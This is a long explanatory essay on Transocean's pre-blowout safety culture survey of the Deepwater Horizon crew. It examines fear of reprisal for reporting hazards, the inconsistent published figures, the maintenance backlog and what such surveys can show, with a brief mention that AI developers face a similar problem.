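# Transocean's 2010 safety culture survey and the fear of reporting, on the Deepwater Horizon and at AI developers

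## The rig, the companies and what a safety culture review measures

The Deepwater Horizon was a floating drilling rig that caught fire and sank in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, after oil and gas burst out of the well beneath it. Eleven people died, and the well leaked for 87 days, causing the largest oil spill in U.S. history. Five weeks before the fire, staff of Lloyd's Register, a British firm that inspects ships and advises companies on risk, spent several days on board asking the crew about safety. They did so for Transocean, which owned the rig. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, in *Lessons Learned* (2011), reported that 46 percent of the crew members surveyed thought some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The reviewers still found the rig "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety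 management". Other companies that ask their staff whether they dare to report danger face the same problem, and these could include the developers of the most capable AI systems.

### The companies and the blowout

BP's Macondo well lay 40 to 50 miles off the coast of Louisiana. BP held the lease and designed the well, Transocean owned the rig and drilled for BP under contract, and Halliburton supplied the cement. *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012), by the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council, explains that a drilling contractor works from the operator's plan for the well, while the operator often relies on suppliers and consultants for parts of that plan. Overall responsibility for decisions stays with the operator, in this case BP. The rig sailed under the flag of the Republic of the Marshall Islands, whose Maritime Administrator reported in the *Deepwater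 Horizon Marine Casualty Investigation Report* (2011) that 126 people were aboard on 20 April. Transocean's employees were the largest group, and nine of the eleven dead worked for the company.

That day the crew was plugging the well so it could be left safely until BP brought in a production facility to extract the oil. Cement at the bottom should have kept the oil and gas in the rock, but it had not sealed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) describes what happened next. BP and Transocean staff tested the cement and misread the result as a pass. The crew then began to replace the drilling mud, a heavy fluid whose weight holds oil and gas down, with seawater. The only physical barrier left was the blowout preventer, a device on the seabed that a crew can close to seal a well, and it was open. Oil and gas flowed for almost an hour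 before anyone noticed. By the time the crew closed the preventer, some of the gas was already above it and rising toward the rig.

The gas exploded at about 9:50 p.m. A second, stronger explosion cut all electrical power. The crew tried to disconnect the rig from the well and failed, so the well kept feeding the fire until the rig sank on the morning of 22 April. The other 115 people got off alive. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) counts 16 injured among them. The Chemical Safety Board counts 17, the number who went straight to hospital.

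### Personal safety and process safety

Most injuries on a rig have ordinary causes, such as a slip on a wet deck or a load crushing a hand. Preventing them is called personal safety, or occupational safety by some authors. Process safety is the prevention of rare major accidents such as blowouts, fires and explosions. A company can be good at personal safety and poor at process safety because, as the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council pointed out, large accidents mostly arise from causes that a personal safety programme does not target. Gloves and tidy decks, for example, don't prevent the cement at the bottom of a well from failing.

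One measure of process safety on a rig is how quickly the crew notices a kick, an inflow of oil or gas from the rock into the well. On 8 March 2010 the Macondo well kicked, flowed for about 30 minutes and took in 35 barrels before the crew caught it. In 2009, by Transocean's own count, its crews caught 84 percent of kicks before they reached 20 barrels. The March kick was a poor result on the skill that mattered in the blowout six weeks later, but a kick that injures nobody does not change the injury rate.

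Blowouts are also rare, which makes the risk harder to judge. Suppose one rig has a 1 in 100 chance of a blowout each year and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The first has a 93 percent chance of going seven years without a blowout, and the second has a 99 percent chance. An owner therefore learns very little from seven years without a blowout about which rig he has, although one is ten times as dangerous. He learns even less from seven years without a lost-time injury (an injury that keeps a worker off the job), since that is a record of injuries and not of blowouts.

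The U.S. Chemical Safety Board collected cases of major accidents at sites with good injury records. A Phillips chemical plant ran for several million working hours without a lost-time injury before explosions there killed 23 workers in 1989. On 2 April 2010, eighteen days before the Macondo blowout, an explosion killed seven people at a Tesoro refinery in Washington State, a few weeks after the refinery won a national safety award based on injury records. BP and Transocean executives were touring the Deepwater Horizon on the day of the blowout, partly to celebrate its low injury rate.

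Transocean's safety management had the same emphasis. Its two main tools on a rig were the THINK plan, in which workers identify the hazards of a task before starting it, and the START card, on which they note safe or unsafe behaviour they have seen. Both depend on what a person can observe, and missing safety glasses are much easier to observe than a weak barrier thousands of feet down. Safety determined 20 percent of senior managers' bonuses, and the company calculated that part from recordable injuries, the potential severity of incidents and dropped objects. In September 2009 Steven Newman, Transocean's president, complained to colleagues that the company's supposed early warnings were "all just different incident metrics" and had nothing to do with preventing accidents.

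### Safety culture and safety climate

Safety culture is the shared values and habits that determine how much weight an organization gives safety in practice. The National Commission and the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council both quote a definition from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. That definition covers attitudes, competencies and patterns of behaviour as well as values. The National Commission also defined safety culture more simply as doing the right thing when no one is watching. A survey measures safety climate, a narrower concept that refers to what employees say at one moment about how seriously their organization takes safety.

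Suppose a worker on the drill floor fills in a questionnaire about whether his company wants him to report hazards. He knows that Transocean demands a START card from him every day, so he ticks "agree". His honest answer is part of the safety climate. A week later he watches his crew skip a check to make up lost time. Whether he writes that on his card, and what then happens to him and to the man who skipped the check, depends on the safety culture. The questionnaire could have revealed this only if it had included a question about such cases and he had been willing to answer it.

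The U.S. Chemical Safety Board used the organizational psychologist Edgar Schein's picture of culture as an iceberg. Stated values, written policies and visible conduct are above the water, and the norms and assumptions that drive what people do are below it. People could not put many of these norms and assumptions into words. The Board advised comparing what a company says with what its people do, and treating any gap as evidence about the norms and assumptions below the surface.

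People often use "safety culture" and "safety climate" interchangeably. Lloyd's Register put both in the title of its reports for Transocean, as "Safety Culture/Climate". A strong climate score shows that the staff speak well of safety at the company, but a reader who doesn't separate the two terms can easily take it as proof that the company is safe.

### How a worker could report a problem

A Transocean worker who saw something dangerous could tell his supervisor, write it on a START card or take it to the company's managers in Houston. Each route brought his complaint to people with different kinds of power over him, so he may have feared some routes more than others.

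Talking to a supervisor is quick and leaves no written record, and the supervisor can often fix the problem on the spot. But the worker cannot stay anonymous, and the route is close to useless if the supervisor is the one cutting corners. How frightening it is depends heavily on the people in charge offshore. British inspectors who visited four Transocean rigs in the North Sea in 2009 heard complaints on more than one rig of bullying, harassment and intimidation by offshore managers, as SHP Online reported in *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs*. By contrast, most of the Deepwater Horizon's crew told Lloyd's Register that they felt able to take a concern to the rig's managers and expected support if it was justified.

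Every Transocean worker on the rig had to hand in a written START card each day and got 15 minutes of the shift to fill it in. Since a card often described what a colleague had done, writing one could feel like informing on him. One worker told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that he had seen people lose their jobs after someone wrote a bad card about them. Another said that people tried not to "rat people out". This fear is partly for other people, so a survey question about the respondent's own safety from reprisal would not capture all of it. Workers could safely meet the daily quota by writing about something trivial, and crew members did complain that the rule produced unnecessary cards. They also said that safety meetings on the rig focused on the number of cards and paid little attention to their contents.

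Taking a problem to Houston meant going over the heads of the managers a worker lived and worked with offshore. It was also the only route for problems the rig could not solve itself, which were probably the expensive ones. The crew told Lloyd's Register that they had little influence at that level. This sense of futility is easy to mistake for fear, because both keep people silent. According to the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council, the marks of a good safety culture include people raising concerns without fear of retaliation and seeing their reports as meaningful to the organization. A company that has dealt with the fear may still receive no reports if its staff believe nobody in head office reads them.

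Several companies worked on the rig, and BP, the operator, made many of the decisions that mattered most for the well. A Transocean worker with doubts about the plan might therefore have had to question his employer's customer. Incidents also went unreported for reasons other than fear. BP required its staff to enter well control incidents in its corporate reporting system, but nobody entered the kick of 8 March. The BP manager responsible for the well team later told the company's investigators that he had not known he had to.

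A survey that asks a single question about "reporting safety concerns" will collect answers about whichever route each respondent has in mind. Someone who talks freely to his supervisor but would never write to Houston could truthfully answer either way.

### What a review consists of

A safety culture review normally combines a questionnaire with interviews, group discussions and a check of documents. Lloyd's Register's review for Transocean covered hundreds of employees, onshore and on four rigs, through surveys and interviews.

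The questionnaire is the only part of a review that can reach nearly everyone, and staff can fill it in without giving their names. Reviewers usually group the questions by theme. The *Sample Safety Culture Survey Report*, a template for offshore companies, presents overall results for each "safety factor", such as leadership or the management of hazards, and then results for the individual questions within each factor, alongside free-text answers. A manager who reads only the overall results can miss a bad answer to one question about reprisals if the average for its group is good.

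Interviews allow follow-up questions, which tick-box surveys don't. If a worker says that people are afraid, the interviewer can ask whom they fear and what happened to the last person who spoke up. But the interviewer knows who is talking. Reviewers can interview senior managers as well as workers. After an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker surveyed the refinery workforce and interviewed corporate managers. It concluded that BP had not established a trusting and open environment.

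Focus groups bring out experiences that workers share, because one worker's story prompts another's. But they seem a poor place for workers to admit fear, at least if the person they're afraid of, or a friend of his, is in the room.

Reviewers can check what people say against documents. They can read a few months of START cards to see whether anyone ever reported something awkward, or compare a rig's accident records with what the crew remembers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary*, which deals with a recommendation to the federal offshore regulator after the blowout, puts willingness to report incidents and near-misses first among the things an offshore culture programme should measure. Reviewers can still miss problems in the documents they read. Transocean audited each part of its business at least every 30 months, and summarized its last such audit of the Deepwater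 Horizon in July 2009. The auditors had the rig's THINK plans for safety-critical tasks, several of which the Chemical Safety Board later found vague and lacking detail on the hazards of the particular well. Their only remark was that the plans should mention the company's management system more.

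## Late 2009 to March 2010: why Transocean ordered the review and how it was done

### Four deaths and a halt across the fleet

Four Transocean employees died on the company's rigs in 2009, in separate accidents within a 92-day period. The company temporarily stopped work on its entire fleet. In March 2013, Newman, by then chief executive as well as president, testified at the federal trial in New Orleans over responsibility for the blowout. When a plaintiffs' lawyer pressed him on the deaths, he answered that the only conclusion to draw was that "we had a problem", the Associated Press reported.

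Newman ordered an outside review not only because of the deaths but also because Transocean had had a number of "high-potential incidents", which hurt nobody but could easily have done so. His example was a piece of equipment falling to the deck and missing everyone. The Deepwater Horizon had a near miss in May 2008. Workers took out a section of seawater pipe, someone who didn't know this opened a valve, and water flooded into one of the columns that keep the rig afloat. Transocean moved 77 people to standby vessels, and the damage came to $920,000. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, nobody properly investigated the incident.

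However, Transocean told its shareholders that in 2009 it had achieved its "best-ever" rate of recordable injuries, its usual measure of safety, and reported the four deaths in the same sentence. The rate was 0.77 for every 200,000 hours worked, or less than one recordable injury a year among a hundred full-time workers. Four deaths barely change this rate because it counts a death the same as a broken finger. Transocean's chief executive repeated the claim of a best-ever rate to Congress in May 2010.

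At the trial, the plaintiffs' lawyers also pointed to six "riser unloading" events on Transocean rigs in 2009, according to the summary of testimony in Oil & Gas IQ's *Gavels in the Gulf*. The riser is the pipe that connects the seabed to the rig. It unloads when rising gas expands inside it and throws the drilling mud out at the top, as happened at Macondo.

Some Transocean executives evidently thought the trouble was more than bad luck. According to Bloomberg, a lawyer at the trial said they had written in internal memos about the firm's "lost safety culture". The lawyer was questioning a different Transocean executive, so it isn't clear who wrote the phrase, when, or how seriously they meant it. It fits Newman's complaint in September 2009 that the company's early warnings were all incident metrics.

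Several outside organizations inspected or audited Transocean in 2009. The Coast Guard examined the Deepwater Horizon in June and noted no discrepancies. Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian certification firm, audited Transocean's safety management on behalf of the Marshall Islands and in April found no evidence that the company had ever completed a plan to correct eight failings on another rig, the Transocean Driller. In September, BP's inspectors spent five days on the Deepwater Horizon and counted 390 overdue maintenance routines, totaling 3,545 hours of work. The Coast Guard's investigators later pointed out that no single body had all of this information.

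Certificates were also a poor guide. Det Norske Veritas endorsed Transocean's company-wide safety certificate on 21 April 2010, while the Deepwater Horizon was on fire. It later explained that it audits management systems and does not investigate accidents. Inspections of this kind look mainly at paperwork and equipment. For its review, Transocean wanted someone to ask the staff.

### When Transocean commissioned the review

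Transocean announced the review on 21 October 2009. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites a company document of that date on the launch of an evaluation of safety processes and culture, and says Transocean commissioned the review "months before" the blowout, after the four fatal accidents. Lloyd's Register told Energy Voice, a trade publication, that Transocean had commissioned it in November 2009. Both dates can be right, because a company can announce a review before hiring anyone to carry it out.

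The New York Times, which obtained the reports in the summer of 2010, wrote that Transocean had commissioned the review a month before the disaster, and other outlets repeated this. The evidence is against that date. Besides the October document and Lloyd's Register's statement, Newman testified that the 2009 accidents had prompted him to order the review, and the shareholder letter for 2009 describes a "thorough review of our safety systems" as already under way. The newspaper probably confused the review's start with two events in March 2010, when Lloyd's Register's staff visited the rigs and Transocean commissioned a separate equipment assessment from ModuSpec, a company in the same group as Lloyd's Register.

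Transocean ordered the review in the autumn of 2009, months before the Macondo kick of 8 March 2010. The timing points to the accidents of 2009 as the reason. There is no sign that anyone was worried about the Deepwater Horizon in particular, and at the trial Newman still called it one of the company's best performing rigs.

The earlier date is to Transocean's credit, because the company looked for problems well before the blowout. But it also means the process was slow. About twenty weeks passed between the announcement and the first interviews on the Deepwater Horizon, and the division summary is dated 2 July 2010, more than eight months after the announcement. Lloyd's Register told Energy Voice that the purpose was to "proactively understand" Transocean's safety culture, which is a generous description of a review that followed four deaths.

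### Four rigs and the Houston office

The review covered Transocean's North America Division. Lloyd's Register examined the Houston office and four rigs in the Gulf of Mexico, the Deepwater Horizon, the Marianas, the Discoverer Clear Leader and the Development Driller II. Transocean had roughly fifteen rigs in the Gulf by Energy Voice's count, so the review included about one in four. Energy Voice does not explain how Transocean or Lloyd's Register picked them. Choosing the best or the most troubled rigs would make the results look better or worse than the fleet as a whole.

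All four rigs worked on the Macondo well or the response to its blowout. The Marianas started drilling the well in October 2009, and the Deepwater Horizon later took over. After the blowout, the Development Driller II drilled one of the two relief wells, and the Discoverer Clear Leader helped contain the oil. This may be only because few rigs can work in water that deep.

Lloyd's Register's staff visited the rigs in March. *Workers on Deepwater Horizon Worried About Safety Before Oil Spill*, by the law firm Parker Waichman, summarizes the fullest account of the visit to the Deepwater Horizon, which the New York Times published. Two reviewers were on the rig from 12 to 16 March, arriving four days after the kick. They held focus groups and one-on-one interviews with at least 40 Transocean workers.

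Transocean had 79 people on the rig on 20 April. If the number was similar in March, the reviewers interviewed about half of the company's staff on board, which is good coverage for such a slow method. But rig crews work in rotation, so a five-day visit misses whoever is on leave. All 40 interviewees were also Transocean employees, while 47 of the 126 people on board on 20 April worked for BP, Halliburton or other firms. The reviewers therefore did not interview the people best placed to describe how BP responded to bad news.

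Parker Waichman's summary does not give the number of the 40 who were interviewed privately. Interviewing all 40 that way would have been feasible, at four a day for each reviewer. But if most of them only sat in a focus group, most had no chance to say in private whom they were afraid of.

The reviewers must also have asked everyone some of the same questions, because the National Commission gave the result on fear of reprisal as a percentage of the crew members surveyed. Parker Waichman and Energy Voice both report answers without giving the exact wording of the questions, the answer choices or the number of people who replied.

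With 40 respondents, each person is worth 2.5 percentage points, so a difference of a few points between two rigs could reflect the answers of only two or three people. The National Commission's figure of 46 percent can't come from exactly 40 answers, since 18 people would be 45 percent and 19 would be 47.5. Some other number of workers must have answered that question.

The New York Times called the review a "confidential survey", and The Bulletin's shortened version of the story, *Workers on doomed rig voiced concern on safety* (2010), uses the same phrase. Lloyd's Register told Energy Voice that its reports were "confidential documents", meaning that Transocean had paid for them and outsiders had no right to read them. A worker who is afraid of his boss needs a different kind of confidentiality, a promise that nobody at the company will learn what he personally said. Neither The Bulletin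 nor Parker Waichman describes the terms the reviewers offered the crew.

Even a firm promise would have offered only limited protection on a rig. Workmates can see who leaves the job to talk to a visitor, and in a group of 40, a manager who reads an anonymous quotation about a particular incident may be able to guess who said it. Crew members did admit to fear, so the promise, whatever it was, worked to some degree, but it is not known how many others kept quiet.

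### The British inspection in the North Sea

When the reviewers boarded the Deepwater Horizon, Transocean already had an outside report on fear among some of its workers. Britain's Health and Safety Executive had inspected four of the company's North Sea rigs in 2009 and sent Transocean its report in February 2010. The regulator's Human and Organizational Factors Team wrote the report, according to *Transocean* (2010), an article on a law firm's website. A spokesperson described it as "non-technical", so it covered how people worked and how managers treated them rather than the machinery.

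The inspectors visited the rigs, and their findings rest largely on what the staff felt and feared. SHP Online, which reported on the document after someone leaked it to a trade union, doesn't say how many people the inspectors spoke to or whether they used a questionnaire. The report is therefore hard to compare with Lloyd's Register's figures. It has no equivalent of the 46 percent, and we can't tell whether the complaints came from a few workers or most of them.

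The report credited Transocean with good training, with support for its main safety initiatives and with telling staff about incidents. The inspectors were convinced that senior managers cared about the safety of the workforce. But they thought an organizational culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance" was putting safety at risk. Workers expected punishment if they were involved in an accident. Some tried to avoid risky jobs for fear of making a mistake and being fired. Bullying by offshore managers was making some people ill with stress.

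The inspectors also found that the reaction people expected from managers was "affecting reporting rates, such that some events go unreported". Unreported injuries are missing from the count, so fear among workers may have lowered the best-ever injury rate that Transocean was celebrating. The inspectors saw four rigs and the rate covers the whole fleet, so there is no way to tell how much of the improvement, if any, came from unreported injuries.

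The inspectors attributed part of the problem to senior management. Transocean's health and safety policy emphasized individual involvement, personal responsibility and accountability, although incidents usually result from failures of management control. According to The Guardian, quoted in *Spotlight on safety* (White, 2010), the report also criticized the company for not looking at the human side of safety in a "structured and systematic manner". The regulator issued no enforcement notices.

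Transocean replied publicly in September 2010. It said that the report had confirmed its commitment to a culture "based on trust and respect", and it named the Health and Safety Executive and Lloyd's Register as examples of the outside assessments it welcomed. In the part of the statement that White quoted, Transocean did not address the bullying or the unreported events.

The Gulf rigs may not have been the same as those in the North Sea. They had different offshore managers, and most of the Deepwater Horizon's crew felt able to take a problem to theirs. But the policy statement was company-wide. A reviewer in the Gulf who had read the British report would have known to ask whether anyone had been fired after an accident, and what people had left out of their reports since. Neither SHP Online nor Energy Voice mentions whether Transocean showed the report to Lloyd's Register.

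### The equipment assessment

Five ModuSpec inspectors spent 14 days on the Deepwater Horizon in April 2010 and finished within two weeks of the blowout, so Transocean had very little time to act on what they found. That is 70 days of labour on one rig's machinery, against ten days for the two people who interviewed its crew. The equipment assessment runs to 112 pages. The rig report has 33, according to Olmos (2010), in *Deepwater Horizon workers knew of problems before explosion*, a piece on a socialist news site that drew on the New York Times.

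The inspectors found a worn rig. All eight of the thrusters that held it in position had leaking seals. Pipes for fighting fires were corroded, and some valves had seized. Watertight doors did not work, and electrical relays were overheating. There were faults in the ballast system, which keeps the rig level, and at least one of the pumps for drilling mud was in "bad condition". The electrical equipment on the drill floor, where a spark can ignite gas, was also in bad condition, and Transocean had not kept proper track of it.

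Published counts of the faults differ. Newspapers reported in July 2010 that at least 26 components and systems were in "bad" or "poor" condition. Energy Voice later reported at least 36 pieces of equipment in poor repair that could lead to death, serious injury or environmental damage. Both figures come from the New York Times. They may refer to different categories in the same assessment, or one may be wrong.

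The most serious entry concerned the blowout preventer. The manufacturer, Cameron, had last certified some of the preventer's parts on 13 December 2000, although industry guidelines called for inspection and certification every three to five years. Transocean had replaced that schedule with what it called condition-based maintenance, which meant servicing parts when their condition required it rather than at fixed intervals. The company said this was better. The Coast Guard could not test the claim because Cameron doesn't show its maintenance guidelines to outsiders. The Coast Guard also found no evidence that Transocean had consulted Cameron before leaving the manufacturer's programme.

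None of this proves that poor maintenance caused the disaster. New thruster seals would not have kept the cement from failing or the crew from misreading the test. But the Coast Guard's investigators could not rule out that the neglected electrical equipment on the drill floor had ignited the gas.

Transocean's defence was that the backlog looked worse than it was. A computer report from the day before the blowout listed 222 overdue tasks. William Ambrose, who led the company's internal investigation, testified in 2013 that most were low priority and that nothing on the list "would say 'Stop this rig'". He was defending his employer, but his point is partly fair, because a count of overdue tasks doesn't show how serious each one is. BP's inspectors had also looked at priorities, however, and in September 2009 they had found many high-priority jobs among the 390. When they checked again on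 29 March 2010, numerous items were still open, most of which they had wanted done within two months.

The records were doubtful. Ambrose acknowledged that a January 2008 audit had found workers reporting maintenance jobs as completed when they weren't. He added that a worker could be dismissed for mishandling such reports. If so, a mechanic who had signed off on a job he hadn't done had a strong reason not to correct the record, and the list of 222 may have been too short.

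Norway's offshore safety regulator had come to a similar view of the company in May 2007, when it found that Transocean did not meet the country's maintenance rules and considered this serious enough to give notice of an order. The Deepwater Horizon's crew complained to Lloyd's Register that drilling took priority over planned maintenance. BP's inspectors had already documented the maintenance backlog and ModuSpec's inspectors would soon describe its effects, so on this subject, at least, the workers' accounts in interviews match what two other teams saw.

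## What the crews told the reviewers

Most of what outsiders know about the crews' answers comes from two official reports and two newspaper articles. The National Commission summarized the survey on one page of *Lessons Learned*, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board quoted the division summary's main passage on the Deepwater Horizon. The New York Times published an article on the rig report in July 2010 and another on all four rigs in August, and many outlets copied or condensed them. "Workers" means the Deepwater Horizon's crew in the July article but often means the crews of all four rigs in the August one, which may have caused some of the confusion over the numbers.

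### The figures on fear

The National Commission's 46 percent figure for fear of reprisal is a share of the "crew members surveyed". That phrase could mean only the Deepwater Horizon's crew, since the figure comes soon after a remark about that rig, or the crews of all four rigs where interviews took place, which the same paragraph mentions.

The New York Times gave other numbers in August. Energy Voice relayed that about 43 percent of workers on the four rigs, and about 54 percent on the Deepwater Horizon, expressed fear of reprisal for reporting problems. A full copy of the article, NBC News Clone's *Gulf oil rig's owner had safety issue at 3 other wells*, gives 61 percent for the Marianas. It also reports that around 46 percent of workers on the four rigs, and about the same share on the Deepwater Horizon, said some of the workforce was uncomfortable calling a "time out for safety", meaning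 stopping a job that looks dangerous.

The July accounts gave the share of workers who felt they could report actions leading to a potentially risky situation without reprisal. Reuters' *Gulf rig worker survey showed safety concerns* put it at fewer than half of those surveyed, and listed forgetting to do something, damaging equipment and dropping an object from a height as examples of such actions. The New York Times put it at "only about half", as quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2010).

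| Share | Reported wording of the question | Who answered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | Some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations | "Crew members surveyed" | *Lessons Learned* |
| About 43% | Feared reprisals for reporting problems | Workers on the four rigs | Energy Voice, from the New York Times |
| About 54% | Feared reprisals for reporting problems | Deepwater Horizon workers | Energy Voice, from the New York Times |
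| About 61% | Feared reprisals for reporting problems | Marianas workers | NBC News Clone, from the New York Times |
| Fewer than half | Could report actions leading to a potentially risky situation without reprisal | Deepwater Horizon workers | Reuters |
| "Only about half" | Could report actions leading to a potentially risky situation without reprisal | Deepwater Horizon workers | World Socialist Web Site, from the New York Times |
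| Around 46% | Some of the workforce was uncomfortable calling a "time out for safety" | Workers on the four rigs; about the same on the Deepwater Horizon | NBC News Clone, from the New York Times |

Each source paraphrased the questionnaire without printing it. Reuters' version is probably the closest to the original, because a journalist is unlikely to have made up such specific examples.

The figures 46 and 54 add up to 100, which may explain the disagreement. Suppose 46 percent of the Deepwater Horizon's workers agreed that they could report a risky action without reprisal. Reuters would then be right to write "fewer than half", the New York Times could call it "about half", and the other 54 percent would be the workers who expressed fear. The Commission would have mistaken the share who were not afraid for the share who were. If this inference is right, the 54 percent could include people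 who ticked "not sure", who might not have feared reprisal but were unwilling to rule it out.

The Commission could also have mixed up two questions, since its figure matches the one for "time out for safety" and both sentences contain the phrase "some of the workforce". Or it may have reported a separate question that the newspapers left out. That seems less likely, because more workers should agree that others are afraid than that they are afraid themselves. A worker who isn't afraid can still know a colleague who is. But what was being reported may have made a difference. A worker can report an unsafe situation, such as a loose handrail, without accusing anybody, while reporting a dropped tool means reporting a mistake, either his own or a workmate's.

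For the Deepwater Horizon, 54 percent is the better figure because it fits both July accounts. It should be cited for the question about reporting mistakes and risky actions, not for a general question about "safety concerns". On any of these readings, roughly half the crew would not say they could report such things safely.

### What forty answers can show

The precision of the 54 percent figure depends on how many people answered the question, and nobody has published that number. Parker Waichman's "at least 40" counts the workers who took part in focus groups and interviews, and a different number may have answered this question. It cannot have been exactly 40, because no whole number of people out of 40 rounds to 54 percent, but 22 out of 41 does, as does 27 out of 50.

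With 40 as a working figure, the usual formula for a 95 percent confidence interval gives:

$$0.54 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.54 \times 0.46}{40}} = 0.54 \pm 0.154$$

The interval runs from about 39 to 69 percent. If we drew many random groups of 40 from the same large workforce and calculated an interval for each, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true share. This interval contains the Commission's 46 percent, the 43 percent for the four rigs and the 61 percent for the Marianas, so the survey can't show that the Deepwater Horizon's crew was more afraid than Transocean's Gulf crews in general.

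The formula assumes that the 40 came from a very large group, but they were about half of a crew of about 79 Transocean employees, so the interval is too wide. Correcting for this gives a range of 43 to 65 percent, with the four-rig figure at the edge. If the full roster was twice as large because half the workers were on leave, the range is 41 to 67 percent. None of these ranges accounts for workers who were afraid to admit their fear, and including them would give a higher share.

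The comparison with the four-rig average also obscures a difference between the rigs, because the average includes the Deepwater Horizon and the Marianas. If the same number of workers answered on each rig, the Discoverer Clear Leader and the Development Driller II must have averaged only 28 or 29 percent for the overall figure to be 43 percent. That is 29 points below the other pair, a gap that chance would very rarely produce with 40 answers per rig. The gap shrinks if more people answered on the two calmer rigs. With 100 answers on each of those and 40 on each of the others, the calmer pair would average 37 percent, and the 20-point gap would still be unlikely to be due to chance. So fear probably varied from rig to rig, and the Deepwater Horizon was probably among the more fearful, even though 40 answers are too few to distinguish it from the average.

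### Blame, cards and the safety manual

Nearly 40 percent of the workers interviewed on the four rigs said that company officials typically investigated problems only to assign blame, according to The New York Times' *Oil Rig’s Owner Had Safety Issue at 3 Other Wells* (2010). A worker on the Discoverer Clear Leader complained that after an incident "they focus on the paper rather than the process that was gone through". British inspectors had heard similar complaints about blame on Transocean's North Sea rigs the year before.

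Nearly 40 percent said this. Although they were a minority, a minority of this size can undermine a large share of investigations, because each one depends on the few people who saw what happened. Suppose three men were on the drill floor when a pipe slipped, and one of them expects the investigators to look for a culprit. He has a reason to keep quiet about what he did or saw, which the other two may not know.

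The workers' complaints about the START cards were closer to unanimous. Behreandt (2010), drawing on the New York Times, reported in *For BP and Transocean, Signs of Deadly Errors Preceded Explosion* that almost all the workers thought the system for reporting hazards was "counter productive". The complaint therefore can't have come only from the fearful half of the crew. A manager in Houston who looked only at the number of cards would have concluded that the crew reported hazards constantly.

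The crews also disliked the safety manual. The National Commission quoted complaints that it was "unstructured", "hard to navigate" and "not written with the end user in mind". Some crews added that it did not clearly separate what the company required from how to do it. Drillers need that distinction to know which steps they may adapt to a particular well. A worker on the Marianas said the manual seemed "written for the courtroom, not the oil field". He may have been joking, but his remark fits the complaint about blame, because a company that writes rules to protect itself after an accident can easily find one that somebody broke.

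### Maintenance, staffing and experience

Workers on the Deepwater Horizon told the reviewers that company plans were poorly carried out and that they "often saw unsafe behaviors on the rig", The Bulletin reported. Some said equipment was unreliable because drilling came before maintenance, and one described the managers' approach as "Run it, break it, fix it", according to CBS News' *Gulf Rig Workers Had Big Safety Concerns*. Another said that in nine years the rig had never been in dry dock, where a shipyard can repair parts that are under water or in use at sea. "We can only work around so much," he said, according to a New York Times extract published by the Society of Environmental Journalists.

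A worker on the Marianas explained why the company might put off repairs. His rig earned $550,000 a day, he said, and "unless it's a sink that needs fixing it isn't getting fixed". A month in a shipyard would cost $16.5 million in lost income, plus the repairs themselves. Neither the crew nor the managers on the rig can decide to take it out of service. The workers were guessing at the company's motives, but other inspectors had documented the maintenance backlog on the Deepwater Horizon, so the guess was at least reasonable.

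The National Commission reported that fewer workers, 15 percent, felt there were not always enough people to carry out work safely. The reviewers were more worried about the crews' inexperience. They concluded that Transocean had promoted many crew members and front-line supervisors before they had spent enough time on the job to appreciate the hazards. They also thought that the risks were growing with the workload. The Commission quoted them as saying that the crews "don't always know what they don't know". In the reviewers' view, workers who believed they were fully aware of all the hazards were very probably wrong.

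This finding limits what the rest of the survey can show, because an inexperienced driller can't report a danger he has never heard of. If the reviewers were right about experience, the crews' confidence in their own safety was weaker evidence than their complaints, since it takes much less training to see that a pump is broken than to recognize that a pressure reading is wrong.

### What the crews praised

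In the division summary, the reviewers judged the Deepwater Horizon favourably overall. They rated the rig "relatively strong", described a strong team culture and mutual trust between crews, and called the rig's safety culture "robust, largely fair, and inclusive". They thought this contributed to a "just culture", which usually means that an organization punishes recklessness but not honest mistakes, so that people can own up to them.

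Almost all participants felt able to raise a safety concern and believed that somebody would act on it if the matter was "within the immediate control of the rig". Government Executive's *Fear Kills* (2010) quoted this finding, even though the column used the survey as a warning about organizations that discourage honest talk.

Workers on the Deepwater Horizon praised their supervisors several times for supporting legitimate concerns, and said that supervisors passed problems up the line of management when appropriate. This suggests that few workers had to consider whether their supervisor would back them before reporting an ordinary hazard.

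Workers on the other rigs gave similar answers. The reviewers wrote that workers on the four rigs generally saw managers and supervisors as approachable and visible, and thought they set a good example of the company's commitment to safety. Workers generally praised the rigs' leaders despite several recent changes of management, so the praise was not just loyalty to one popular boss. NBC News Clone's copy of the August article also reports high trust at the rig level.

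Almost 87 percent of workers believed they had enough time to work according to the rules and procedures. This matters because people accuse Transocean of putting production first, and time pressure is the most obvious way that production makes workers cut corners. The result is consistent with the complaints about maintenance, since a mechanic can have enough time for every job on today's list while his managers keep the big jobs off it. Workers also generally thought there were enough staff to manage safety, though some questioned whether the company could keep its skilled people.

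The crew of the Deepwater Horizon thought well of the THINK process. The division summary called it "sound" and said that it "contributed to safe working practices". The crew's dislike of the START cards is more believable because they did not dislike every safety programme from Houston.

The crew also felt good about safety on the rig, but they judged it largely by the absence of lost-time incidents, and called that record a "key driver" of safe behaviour. By Transocean's account, the rig had gone seven years without one. Such a record reveals little about process safety, and it may have put some pressure on workers and their supervisors not to report an injury, such as a sprained back, that would end it.

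How far to trust the crew's praise for their supervisors depends on how freely they spoke. They were blunt about Houston, the manual, the cards and the maintenance, so they weren't just telling the reviewers what the company wanted to hear. But it is easier to criticize an office on shore than a supervisor who assigns your work and sleeps down the corridor, so some of the praise may have come from caution. The published findings don't include anything that would settle this, such as a comparison of private interviews with focus groups.

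### Trust on the rig, mistrust of the beach

The findings seem at first to contradict each other, since almost everyone could raise a concern but about half were afraid to report. According to Reuters, the reviewers acknowledged in the summary that the result on reprisals seemed to contradict their own appraisal of trust on the rig.

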